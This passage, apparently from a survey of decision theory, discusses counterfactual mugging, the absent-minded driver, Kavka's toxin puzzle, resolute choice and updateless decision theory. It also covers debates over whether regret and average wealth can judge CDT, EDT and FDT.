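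Defenders of paying have also devised a symmetrical version in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. People who pay always end up with $9,900, and people who refuse get nothing. But an agent who knows that she treats heads and tails alike can take her payment as evidence that she would have paid on the other result too. So she can pay under EDT, and the example doesn't show that she should ignore what she has learned.

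### When the best policy consists of the best acts

In most decisions, a good policy never requires an act that looks bad at the time. Suppose that an agent makes one observation and then one choice. Let xₛ be what she observes in state s, and let π(x) be what her policy π tells her to do after observing x. Assume that:

1. the probability of each state does not depend on her policy
2. she observes and chooses exactly once in each state
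3. her utility in a state depends only on the state and on what she does in it

The average utility of her policy is then:

W(π) = Σₛ P(s) u(π(xₛ), s)

The states can be grouped by what she observes in them. Let Vₓ(a) be the expected utility of act a after she has updated on x, which is Σₛ P(s | x) u(a, s). Then:

W(π) = Σₓ P(x) Vₓ(π(x))

This sum has one term for each possible observation, and her choice after observing x affects only the term for x. So W(π) is highest exactly when, after every observation with positive probability, her policy picks an act with the highest expected utility given that observation. Choosing the best policy therefore can't conflict with choosing the best act after updating.

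The traveller with the train ticket has four policies if she waits to see whether the client's assistant asks for her mobile number. Always buying the fixed ticket is worth −58, and always buying the flexible one is worth −60. Buying the flexible ticket only if he asks is worth −53, and buying it only if he doesn't is worth −65. The best policy is to buy the flexible ticket only if he asks, which is also what she would choose after updating on whether he asked.

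Counterfactual mugging breaks the third assumption. The woman's payoff on heads depends on what she would do on tails, so paying on tails adds $5,000 to the heads term of the sum and subtracts $50 from the tails term. When she updates on tails, she drops the heads term, which contained the whole benefit of paying. Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker's case break the first assumption, because the agent's policy affects the probability that the closed box is full or that she reaches the city.

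The proof doesn't show what an agent should do when an assumption fails. A causal decision theorist can accept every step and still say that the woman should keep her $100.

### The absent-minded driver

A conflict can also arise without any predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

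He cannot plan to do different things at the two exits. If he plans to leave at an exit, he will leave at the first one and get 0, so he plans to continue and get 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, since his plan takes him past both. Leaving now seems worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to change his plan, even though he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed. If he then infers that he would also have left at an earlier exit, he must be at the first one, so he should continue after all.

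Letting chance decide doesn't remove the problem. If he continues at each exit with probability p, his plan is worth:

p² + 4p(1 − p)

This is highest when p is 2/3, which makes the plan worth 4/3. With that plan he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so when he sees an exit, his credence that it is the first should be 0.6. If he now picks a new p for this exit and any later one, its value seems to be:

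0.6 × [p² + 4p(1 − p)] + 0.4 × [p + 4(1 − p)]

By this formula, his original plan is worth 1.6, but continuing with probability 1/3 is worth 1.8.

The driver's problem breaks the proof's second assumption, since he can make the same observation twice on one journey. Piccione and Rubinstein cite a more general result about people who make several choices in a row. If someone always remembers what she has observed and done, her plan is optimal if and only if she never has a reason to revise it along the way. The LessWrong page *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that only the driver's poor memory links his two decisions.

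Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency. When the driver is at one exit, he can decide only what to do there, so he should treat what he does at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he continues at the other exit with probability 2/3. His options are then worth:

- leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- continue: 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

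They are equally good, so he has no reason to regret his plan.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein answer their critics. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later, in identical circumstances. They also reject Gilboa's proposal to treat the driver as two separate agents, each taking the other's behaviour as given. The two agents could settle on a pattern in which one always leaves and the other always continues, with an average payoff of 2, but a driver who can't tell the exits apart could never follow it.

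The reply by Aumann and his co-authors also gives no answer for a driver who cannot randomise, as Wei Dai points out in a LessWrong post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. Such a driver should depart from his plan, whichever plan he has. If his plan is to continue, leaving at the present exit is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If his plan is to leave, he must be at the first exit, and continuing is worth 4 because he will leave at the next one.

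Wei Dai adds that a bad plan can satisfy the rule. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. Driving past both exits is best. But a driver who always leaves knows he is at the first exit. If he continued just this once, he would leave at the second and get nothing. His plan therefore satisfies the rule, even though it earns him 1 instead of 2.

Under updateless decision theory, the driver remembers or recalculates the plan with the highest expected utility as judged from the bar, and follows it. But he never uses his credence about which exit he is at, which Wei Dai finds unsatisfying.

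That credence is strange in any case. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), by Aumann and his co-authors, describes a passenger in a car that leaves the road at each of two exits with probability 1/2. At the start, his credence that the car will reach the end of the road is 1/4. When he sees an exit, he can't tell which one it is, so his credence rises to 1/3. He should refuse to pay $30 at the start for a ticket that returns $100 if the car reaches the end, but buy one when he sees an exit. He could foresee this, so he breaks Belief Reflection, the principle that present credences should match expected later ones. Yet he isn't making a mistake. Although a ticket is a bad buy at the first exit, it is a good enough buy at the second that he gains $5 on average by buying one at every exit he reaches.

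Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, argue that the driver learns something when he sees an exit. In the first of their two models, the driver may miss one exit, both or neither, and he drives past any exit he misses, whatever he planned. When he notices an exit, he learns that he does not miss both. If he did, he would end up at the motel with either plan, so ruling out that case can't change which plan is better. This model removes the conflict, but only by changing the original story so that the driver can miss exits.

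Milano and Perea's second model keeps the original story and adds the driver's uncertainty about the time. The best probability of continuing is then about 0.53, and they argue that a driver using any other probability could accept a series of bets that is sure to lose him money. Judged from the bar, this plan is worth about 1.28 instead of 1.33. A commenter on Wei Dai's post had already arrived at 0.53 and rejected it, because the formula behind it counts a journey past both exits twice although the driver receives only one payoff. The difference arises because a bettor who is offered a bet at every exit should count both exits, whereas a driver planning one journey home should not.

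### The toxin puzzle

The driver forgets his earlier decision, but someone can remember a plan and still have no reason to carry it out. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes an eccentric billionaire who offers a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to be paid. If she forms the intention, the money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink.

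This looks like an easy way to make a million. Kavka argued that she can't do it, and Levy sets out the reasoning in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*:

1. What she does tomorrow afternoon makes no difference to whether she has won the money.
2. So she will have no good reason to drink the toxin, and the pain will be a good reason not to.
3. She knows this tonight.
4. She cannot intend to do something that she knows she will have no good reason to do and a good reason not to do.
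5. So she cannot form the intention, and she cannot win the money.

She might avoid the problem if the intention itself gave her a reason to drink. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff considers Robert Audi's account, on which someone who intends to mow a lawn wants to do that more than anything else. If such wants are reasons, she would have a reason to drink the toxin once she managed to intend to drink it. Mintoff doubts that such accounts succeed. They also don't explain how she could come to want to be ill when she knows she will already have been paid.

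Suppose she would give up $1,000 to avoid the illness. If she would drink the toxin, she can form the intention and ends up with the equivalent of $999,000. If she wouldn't drink it, she gets nothing, so her policy regret is $999,000. But if she does drink it, she has a hindsight regret of $1,000, because she could have poured the toxin away and kept the whole million.

### Bratman's no-regret condition

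Refusing to drink the toxin seems sensible, but people often admire someone who keeps to a plan after it stops looking attractive. In an earlier example, a woman planned to leave a party at ten but stayed until two because she couldn't bring herself to go. Suppose now that she is able to leave, but her preferences change during the evening.

| Utility of each option | Before the party | At ten o'clock | Next morning |
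|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at ten | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Stay until two | 4 | 8 | 4 |

If she acts on the preferences she has at ten o'clock, she will stay. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks she may have good reason to leave. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) starts from the idea that people settle on partial plans, fill in the details later, and rely on these plans to organise what they do over time and with others. A person who plans this way cares about how she will look back on a plan once it is over. Bratman therefore proposes, roughly, that she should keep to a plan if at its end she would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having abandoned it.

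The woman at the party meets this condition, because the next morning she would regret staying. The woman with the toxin doesn't, because by the time her plan is over she has the million whether or not she drank, and she would be glad to have avoided a day of pain. Bratman's condition therefore gives her no reason to drink. Since she can work this out at midnight, it doesn't help her form the intention either.

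At the party, her preference changes and then changes back, so her earlier and later selves both disagree with the self in the middle. With the toxin, her preference about being ill never changes. She only wanted to be someone who would drink it, and that stopped being useful once the money was in her account. Bratman's condition protects her against later regretting an act, but not against policy regret.

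Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman was trying to improve on two rival views. In the first, which he calls sophistication, an agent predicts what she will prefer at each later point and plans only what she expects to carry out. Bratman objects that this can't explain why someone should sometimes stick to a plan against her current preferences. In the second, resolution, an agent carries out a plan because it was the best one to adopt. Bratman thinks this is too rigid because it can stop people from acting on a new assessment of their options. For example, if an old friend arrives at the party at ten, the woman may rightly decide that the evening is worth more than she had thought. She will not regret staying, so Bratman's condition allows her to change her mind.

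Bratman's condition lets a person's later self settle what is rational for her, and it isn't obvious why. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Edward Hinchman asks whether the self who has to act should settle this instead. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), he calls the later standpoint "twice-future", because from it the person looks back on how the self who intended and the self who acted were related.

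Hinchman reports in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* that Bratman later based the condition on a theory of agential authority, which concerns what makes an attitude represent the agent's own standpoint. Hinchman prefers to base it on self-trust. Someone who forms an intention expects not to look back and ask how she could have trusted it. On either account, the regret matters because the woman at the party identifies with the judgement behind it. If she woke up with a headache and resented every party she had ever enjoyed, her regret would be a poor guide to when she should have left.

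### Resolute choice

In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen defended a version of resolution that he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then carries it out, even if she would choose differently were she starting afresh. McClennen argued that she does better than a sophisticated agent, who often has to pay to restrict her own later choices, as Mary does when she pays not to look into the boxes. A resolute Mary would not need to pay, because she could look, see the $10, and still take only box A.

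Resolute choice also conflicts with Hammond's assumption that every point in a decision tree is a fresh start. If someone with the common Allais preferences lets her choice depend on what the other tickets would have paid, she is acting resolutely, so she has to think that her earlier plan can be a reason to act now.

David Gauthier uses a more limited test to defend keeping to a good plan. He holds that an agent should carry out a plan if she expects to do better by completing it than she would have done without adopting it. The table applies this test to three cases, each at the point when the agent has to act.

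| | Keeps to the plan | Abandons it now | Never had the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking the toxin | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Paying the driver, once in the city | −$1,000 | $0 | −$990,000 on average |
| Paying Omega, after tails | −$100 | $0 | $0 |

By Gauthier's test, the woman should drink the toxin and the hitchhiker should pay the driver, because each is better off than she would have been without her plan. A critic will say that the outcome in the last column is no longer possible. By the afternoon, the woman is choosing between $999,000 and $1,000,000, and she can't lose the million by pouring the toxin away. Gauthier answers that if she reasoned like the critic, she would never have got the million. This is true, but two-boxers already accept the same claim about policies when they say they would like to have been one-boxers.

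Gauthier's test doesn't support paying Omega, since after tails the woman would have been $100 better off without her policy of paying. McClennen's argument doesn't clearly support it either, because she hadn't heard of Omega before the coin landed and so had never made a plan to be resolute about. If she pays, she is keeping to a plan that she would have made but didn't. Updateless choice therefore goes further than resolute choice, and its defenders have to say which earlier self would have made the plan and what that self would have known.

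### Which earlier standpoint should judge the policy?

The calculation that favours paying gives heads a probability of 0.5, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where this number comes from. It represents the woman's uncertainty before Omega told her how the coin had landed. If q is her earlier credence in heads, paying is worth more than refusing when:

q × $10,000 > (1 − q) × $100

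This is true when q is greater than 1/101, or about 0.01. An earlier self who was almost certain that the coin would land tails would have told her to refuse, and so would one who knew enough physics to predict the toss, since Nesov's coin is deterministic. The updateless agent has to judge her policy from a time when she did not know the result, but she cannot justify choosing that time by saying that it is always better to judge from ignorance.

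Another case in the comments on Nesov's post raises the same problem about predictors. A second being, No-mega, asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the agent's earlier probability of meeting No-mega, and 1 − p her earlier probability of meeting Omega. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. If she had thought the two beings equally likely, she should refuse, even though she now knows she has met Omega.

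A critic in the same discussion presents this as a dilemma. If the agent judges her policy from before she knew which being she would meet, she has to let No-mega influence her even though he isn't there. If she judges it using everything she knows, including that the coin landed tails, paying only costs her money. She gets the standard answer only if she uses the fact that she has met Omega and ignores the result of the toss.

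Defenders reply that an updateless agent takes her situation into account by asking what her earlier self would have wanted her to do in it. That self would have thought meeting Omega much more likely than meeting Omega in a world where No-mega also hands out rewards. Another reader complains that, for any policy, someone can invent a being who punishes it. These replies help if the earlier self had a reason to expect Omega more than No-mega. Nesov's story doesn't include one, since the woman had heard of neither, so the answer depends on credences she may never have had.

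Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he is not sure the theory is on the right track, and he lists problems that he thinks nobody has solved.

One difficulty concerns ignorance of logic and mathematics. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. If it is odd, it is necessarily odd, so an ideal reasoner would never have given any probability to its being even. To see paying as good, the woman has to imagine a version of herself who hasn't yet worked out the digit but knows enough mathematics to compare the policies. According to Wei Dai, it isn't clear how to make the most obvious version of this idea work.

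Another problem is indexical values, which are preferences about what happens to oneself in particular. Suppose a machine will copy a woman tonight, and tomorrow each copy will be able to give up $10 so that the other receives $100. Tonight she wants both copies to be generous, because she would gain $90 whichever copy she turned out to be. Tomorrow each copy will care about her own money and prefer to keep her $10. Updateless decision theory avoids this conflict by assuming that the agent's preferences are about the world as a whole and don't depend on who or where she is in it. Wei Dai points out that people seem to have indexical values. If such values are permissible, the copy who keeps her $10 isn't making an error by her own standards, and her earlier self's preference is only that of someone in a different position.

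Updateless choice also weakens one of the arguments for maximizing expected utility, which it relies on to rank policies. Hammond's derivation of expected utility assumes that an agent treats each choice as a fresh start. An updateless agent rejects this assumption because she makes only one choice, of a policy. She can still adopt Savage's axioms directly as rules for ranking policies, but she needs a reason other than Hammond's to measure the value of paying by the average of $10,000 and −$100.

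Avoiding policy regret doesn't guarantee that she'll do better than people who ignore it, either. Wei Dai describes a large population of updateless agents with a few causal decision theorists among them. Each agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with a random partner, and nobody can tell which kind of agent their partner is. Suppose 90% are updateless and the payoffs match those in each round of the earlier game against tit for tat. If the updateless agents cooperate, they average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. The causal decision theorists defect and average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

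An updateless agent has no policy regret here. If her procedure recommended defection, everyone who shares it would defect too, and she would average 1. Yet she can see that defectors earn more than she does in the same game. She can answer, much as Rachel did about Irene's million, that the defectors have better opportunities, since most of their opponents cooperate whatever the defectors choose.

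## Whether a decision theory can be judged by the regret it causes

Many arguments that use regret against a decision theory have the same outline:

1. Followers of the theory can foresee that they will regret following it.
2. Followers of a rival theory have no such regret to foresee.
3. So the rival is the better theory.

Arntzenius uses Mary's boxes to argue from regret against EDT, and Yudkowsky uses Rachel's envy of Irene to argue from regret against CDT. Both arguments need a further premise about how regret bears on rationality. The premise might be that a correct theory never leaves its followers with regret they could foresee, that any theory that never does so is correct, or only that, of two theories, the one whose followers have less to regret is better.

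### Regret that no theory can prevent

The man in Damascus will regret whichever city he picks, so it's doubtful that a correct theory would spare people all foreseeable regret. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case of foreseeable regret without a predictor, so the problem doesn't seem to depend on Death's power of prediction.

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and numbered them. Eve may take whichever pieces she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. Satan tells her to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many other pieces, she can also take piece 1 and still stay. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway, so she may as well have piece 1 too.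 The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave.

Suppose Eve must choose all her pieces at once. Satan's reasoning would be sound if she had finitely many options. If a woman's green trousers look better than her other trousers with everything else she owns, her best outfit includes them. But Eve has no best set of pieces. Any infinite set gets her expelled, and she can improve any finite set by adding a piece. Say that piece n is 1/2ⁿ of the apple. If she takes the first ten, she leaves 1/1,024 of the apple, and she knows she could have had half of that by taking piece 11 as well. She can make her regret as small as she likes, but no theory can tell her how to avoid it. (Hammond's theorem does not rule this out, because he requires an option without regret only in finite sets.)

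In another version, Eve decides about the pieces in order, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can bind herself in advance, then once again, for every plan there is a better one. If she can't, and is sure that her choice about one piece will not affect her later choices, she should take every piece when she reaches it. Planning to stop after a million doesn't help, because she will then have the same reason to take one more. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to get herself expelled. They compare her to an infinite group of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so the best he can do for Eve is to take piece 37.

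An evidential decision theorist might tell adviser 37 to refuse, because if the others think as he does, his refusal is evidence that they will refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, reject this advice. They conclude that Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. They also do not think her sequence of choices could be irrational when each choice is rational, since people make decisions one at a time and a rule about whole sequences would not motivate them.

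In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues against excusing a theory on the grounds that it leads to disaster only when people can't bind themselves. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* raises another problem, that people like Eve are open to a money pump although their preferences have no obvious defect. If so, being open to a money pump does not prove that someone is irrational, and the story of the juice stand gives less support to Desire Reflection.

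A critic could make the weaker claim that a theory should never recommend an option its followers will regret if they have one they won't. But in Pruss's three-box case, the only option the agent would not regret gets her $1, while she could expect about $100 from either of the others.

### A theory nobody regrets following

A theory can also be terrible even though its followers never regret anything. Yudkowsky and Soares mention "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent picks the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. Suppose its followers also judge their past choices this way, so they regret a choice only if another option's name came earlier. Learning new facts, thinking again or becoming sure of what they are about to do will never make them regret a choice, because none of these changes how the options' names are spelled.

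Suppose Jill follows this theory in a hospital that labels its drugs differently. Drug C now gives partial relief, and one of A and B cures while the other kills. Jill gives John drug A. He has an even chance of dying, and she will be content with her decision whatever happens to him. If the theory also ranks keeping to it above every other option, she will never want to replace it.

A critic who condemns this Jill but excuses the original one needs a standard for good decisions that doesn't come from regret. The critic might say that she ought to regret killing John, since she cares about him and his death falls short of a cure by 100. But if any shortfall counts against a decision, the original Jill also decided badly, because she was certain to fall short by 10. Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition has a similar difficulty with people whom no analysis can persuade.

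In a less absurd example from Arntzenius, Harry must bet on a baseball game between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and he is 90% sure the Yankees will win.

| | Yankees win (0.9) | Red Sox win (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 | $0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 | −$0.70 |

He should bet on the Yankees. But suppose he reasons that he will either win his bet or lose it. If he wins, a bet on the Red Sox pays $2 instead of $1, and if he loses, it costs him $1 instead of $2. He therefore bets on the Red Sox. The student made the same mistake about her exam. No evidence about whether he will win can change his ranking of the two bets, so he satisfies Weak Desire Reflection and loses an average of 70 cents a game.

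### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Perhaps regret is more useful for comparing theories. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a careful version of this argument from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. In Newcomb's problem, everyone can see in advance that one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing. So CDT commits its followers to an option they can see does worse on average, which is the same complaint as the one about policy regret.

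In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answered for the two-boxers that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He argued that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million for them to take when they chose.

He then asked whether one-boxers must at least agree that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich. To find out, he imagined that the predictor changes sides and leaves the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. Let m₁ be the agent's credence that the million is there if she takes one box, and m₂ her credence that it is there if she takes both. Under EDT, taking one box is better if m₁ is greater than m₂ + 0.001, because the extra $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. There are three possibilities:

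- If one-boxing is irrational, the predictor rewards one-boxers. Then m₁ is close to 1 and m₂ is close to 0, so one-boxing is rational after all.
- If two-boxing is irrational, he rewards two-boxers. Then m₂ is close to 1 and m₁ is close to 0, so two-boxing is rational after all.
- If the two are equally good, he never leaves the million. Then taking both boxes is better by $1,000, so they are not equally good.

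Each possibility contradicts itself, so the predictor can't carry out his plan. Under EDT, if an agent expects a choice to bring a large enough reward, that choice is rational. So followers of EDT, unlike two-boxers, never have to choose while expecting the irrational option to bring the riches. Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff. The two sides can go on disagreeing about whether the one-boxers' money proves anything.

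### Bets that evidential decision theorists lose

Arntzenius looked for a case in which two-boxers could taunt one-boxers, instead of the reverse. In his case, Mary follows EDT and bets on a long series of games on the same terms as Harry. Before each bet, a predictor who is never wrong tells her whether she will win.

| What Mary has heard | Value of betting on the Yankees | Value of betting on the Red Sox |
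|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $0.70 | −$0.70 |
| She will win | $1 | $2 |
| She will lose | −$2 | −$1 |

Whatever she hears, the bet on the Red Sox now looks better, so she makes it every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game. According to Arntzenius, a causal decision theorist keeps his credence of 0.9 that the Yankees will win, bets on them every time, and gains an average of 70 cents.

Wells sets out an objection from Ahmed and Price that this comparison mixes two points of view. Before the announcement, EDT also favours the Yankees. After it, the Red Sox are the better bet for anyone who has heard what Mary has. Among people who hear that they will win, Red Sox bettors get $2 and Yankees bettors get $1. Among those who hear that they will lose, Red Sox bettors lose $1 and Yankees bettors lose $2. So EDT never recommends a bet that Mary expects to do worse, given what she knows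 at the time. Her average is low because people who bet on the Red Sox usually hear that they will lose.

The causal decision theorist's winnings are also in doubt. In a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that this bettor has no idea which bet he will make. Wells considers a bettor who knows that he follows CDT. If he expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that he will lose, he can infer that the Yankees will lose, so he should switch to the Red Sox. But if he expects to bet on the Red Sox and lose, he can infer that the Yankees will win, so he should switch back. Like the man in Damascus, he can't settle on a choice. He would therefore pay a small fee to silence the predictor before the series began, if he could. Mary would do the same, and they would do equally well.

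### A case with equal opportunities

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can say that one-boxers have better opportunities. Wells designed a case to rule out that reply. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box if the coin lands heads, or a bill for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent may buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. Given only these details, every theory recommends taking it for free, which is worth $1,000 on average.

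Wells then adds a predictor, who guesses whether she will buy the box and switches a light on or off.

| | He expects her to buy | He expects her to take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| The box holds the cheque | On or off at random | On |
| The box holds the bill | Off | On or off at random |

The agent can look at the light before she decides, or she can pay a fee of $2,000 to decide without looking. If the predictor is never wrong, her options have these values under EDT:

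| | Buy for $3,000 | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| Without looking, before the fee | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| After seeing the light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| After seeing the light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Suppose the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor must have expected her to. With the light on, the box must then hold the cheque, so she is sure to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, her credence that it holds the cheque is only 2/3. Now suppose the light is off. If she takes the box for free, she can be sure it holds the bill, but if she buys it, there is a 1/3 chance that it holds the cheque. So if she looks, she will buy the box whatever she sees, although she now hopes that she won't. She therefore pays the fee, takes the box for free without looking, and loses an average of $1,000.

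A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free whether the light is on or off, and gains an average of $1,000. The coin gives both agents the same chance of finding the cheque, so the evidential decision theorist can't blame her losses on worse boxes. She envies the causal decision theorist only for choosing differently. Wells considers this a sound argument against EDT.

A defender of EDT might use the excuse that Arntzenius and his co-authors made for Eve. The evidential decision theorist would bind herself to look and then take the box for free if she could, so perhaps she suffers only because she can't. Wells replies that the causal decision theorist can't bind herself either and still does better, so this inability can't explain why the evidential decision theorist ends up poorer. He would accept the excuse only if no theory could avoid the bad result without the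 agent binding herself.

Weatherson reports a different reply from Ahmed, which is that comparing the two agents is unfair because they know different things when they decide whether to pay the fee. Each knows how she will choose later. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers think the closed box is empty and one-boxers think it is full. If that makes the comparison unfair, one-boxers can't argue against two-boxing by asking why two-boxers aren't rich.

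### A game that either theory can win

Weatherson thinks comparisons of average wealth are a bad way to argue for CDT or EDT, and he doesn't conclude that CDT is better. He illustrates the problem with a game in which the winner depends on a number that neither theory uses in the decisions where they disagree.

A demon has predicted only the player's plan for each way a fair coin might land. The player sees how the coin lands and announces "up" or "down". The demon hears this and guesses how the coin landed. At first, he tosses no coins of his own.

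| | The demon guesses heads | The demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, and she says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, and she says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, and she says "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, she clearly should say "up". Suppose the coin lands tails. If the demon expected her to say "up" after tails as well, he learns nothing from her announcement and guesses at random, so "up" is worth 34 and "down" is worth 22. If he expected "down" after tails, he will take "up" to mean heads and "down" to mean tails, so "up" is worth 40 and "down" is worth 44.

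Under EDT, she assumes that the demon has predicted her correctly, so she compares 34 for "up" with 44 for "down" and says "down". Her announcements then reveal how the coin landed, and she averages 42 over the whole game. Causal decision theorists disagree about such choices. Under Gallow's version of CDT, she adds the two values for each option and gets 74 for "up" and 66 for "down". She therefore says "up" whichever way the coin lands, so the demon has to guess at random, and she averages 127.

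If the payoff of 400 is lowered to any amount above zero, Gallow's theory still recommends "up", and EDT still recommends "down" after tails. But if the payoff is below 60, the follower of EDT does better on average. The two theories disagree only about what to do after tails, when the player can no longer receive this payoff.

Weatherson says that his argument doesn't apply to policy-based theories. An updateless agent would always do best on average because she would choose the whole plan with the highest average before the toss. She would choose the plan that averages 127 in the original game, and the one that averages 42 if the payoff were below 60.

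### Problems that reward choices

Yudkowsky and Soares think decision theories should compete on the utility their followers achieve, but only in fair problems. Some problems plainly aren't fair. In a post that shares its title with Lewis's paper, *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz imagines giving a dinner for decision theorists. Those who have defended CDT can choose from a five-star menu, and those who have defended EDT can choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal decision theorists eat better, but nobody would count that in favour of CDT.

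Yudkowsky and Soares propose that a problem is unfair if it rewards or punishes people for how they reach decisions, and fair if it responds only to what they do or are predicted to do. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the reply that its predictor simply rewards irrationality. That reply would explain why alphabetical decision theory did well in a problem built to suit it, since people already know that the theory gives bad advice elsewhere. But using the reply against a new theory means assuming that the theory's advice is irrational.

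Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare with the hitchhiker's case, also counts as fair. In Arntzenius's telling, with the smaller sums from Mary's boxes, followers of CDT and EDT find box A empty and take both boxes, so they get $1. People who would leave the dollar behind even when they can see what is in both boxes find $10 in box A and take it. Arntzenius calls these people insane, and thinks that their being richer hardly shows that they are more rational. But FDT recommends doing what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore count the case as a win for FDT, while Arntzenius thinks it shows that such contests don't measure rationality.

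In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a more extreme case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, while taking the right box, which is empty, costs $100. Long ago, a predictor put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right box, and she left a note explaining this. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

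Under FDT, the agent takes the left box and burns. As a policy, taking the left box is free unless the predictor makes a mistake, while taking the right box always costs $100. Averaged over all cases, the left box is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill replies that someone who knows exactly what each option will lead to should choose the one with the better result, which he regards as a minimal requirement on any decision theory.

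Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, defends the choice in a comment on MacAskill's post. He thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind how agents come to face it. The agents should then be judged on how they do across all the possible outcomes, including the many cases where the predictor expects "left" and there is no bomb. MacAskill finds this standard unconvincing. He argues that a woman who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since learned that she prefers hummus, should not choose avocado because it looked better before. Demski answers that her best policy, judged from before, was to eat whichever she turned out to prefer. His answer deals with the sandwich case, where the best policy consists of the best acts, but the best policy in the bomb case includes an act that is not the best one available.

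MacAskill also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares have not defined fair problems precisely or explained why they matter. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the difficulty with a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. Under FDT he therefore has children and lives a much worse life than a causal decision theorist would.

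If this case is unfair because the outcome depends on what someone else did, then so is the prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, one of the cases in which followers of FDT are supposed to do better. Another way to compare the theories is to ask which one an engineer should build into an agent, but Schwarz points out that the answer depends on the agent's surroundings. If someone punished followers of FDT, the engineer should not build one. For a world like this one, Schwarz would build an agent who follows CDT and cares about other people, since she would cooperate with her twin for the twin's sake.

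MacAskill adds that an act and a kind of person can be judged separately. Even if followers of FDT do better in every fair problem, a causal decision theorist could accept this as a reason to become a follower of FDT and still deny that its followers choose rationally.

### Whether any measure of regret is neutral

Both sides can agree that a comparison is fair only if the people being compared are in the same circumstances, apart from whatever their choices make a difference to. But they disagree about whether taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem makes a difference to what is in it.

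Schwarz therefore asks what it takes for two people to face the same choice. The table gives three answers and the option that does best under each.

| Two people face the same choice if they share | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Mary's baseball bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything outside their control | Both boxes | Both boxes | Yankees |
| The same information when they choose | One box | Both boxes | Red Sox |
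| The same set-up, before they learn anything | One box | One box | Yankees |

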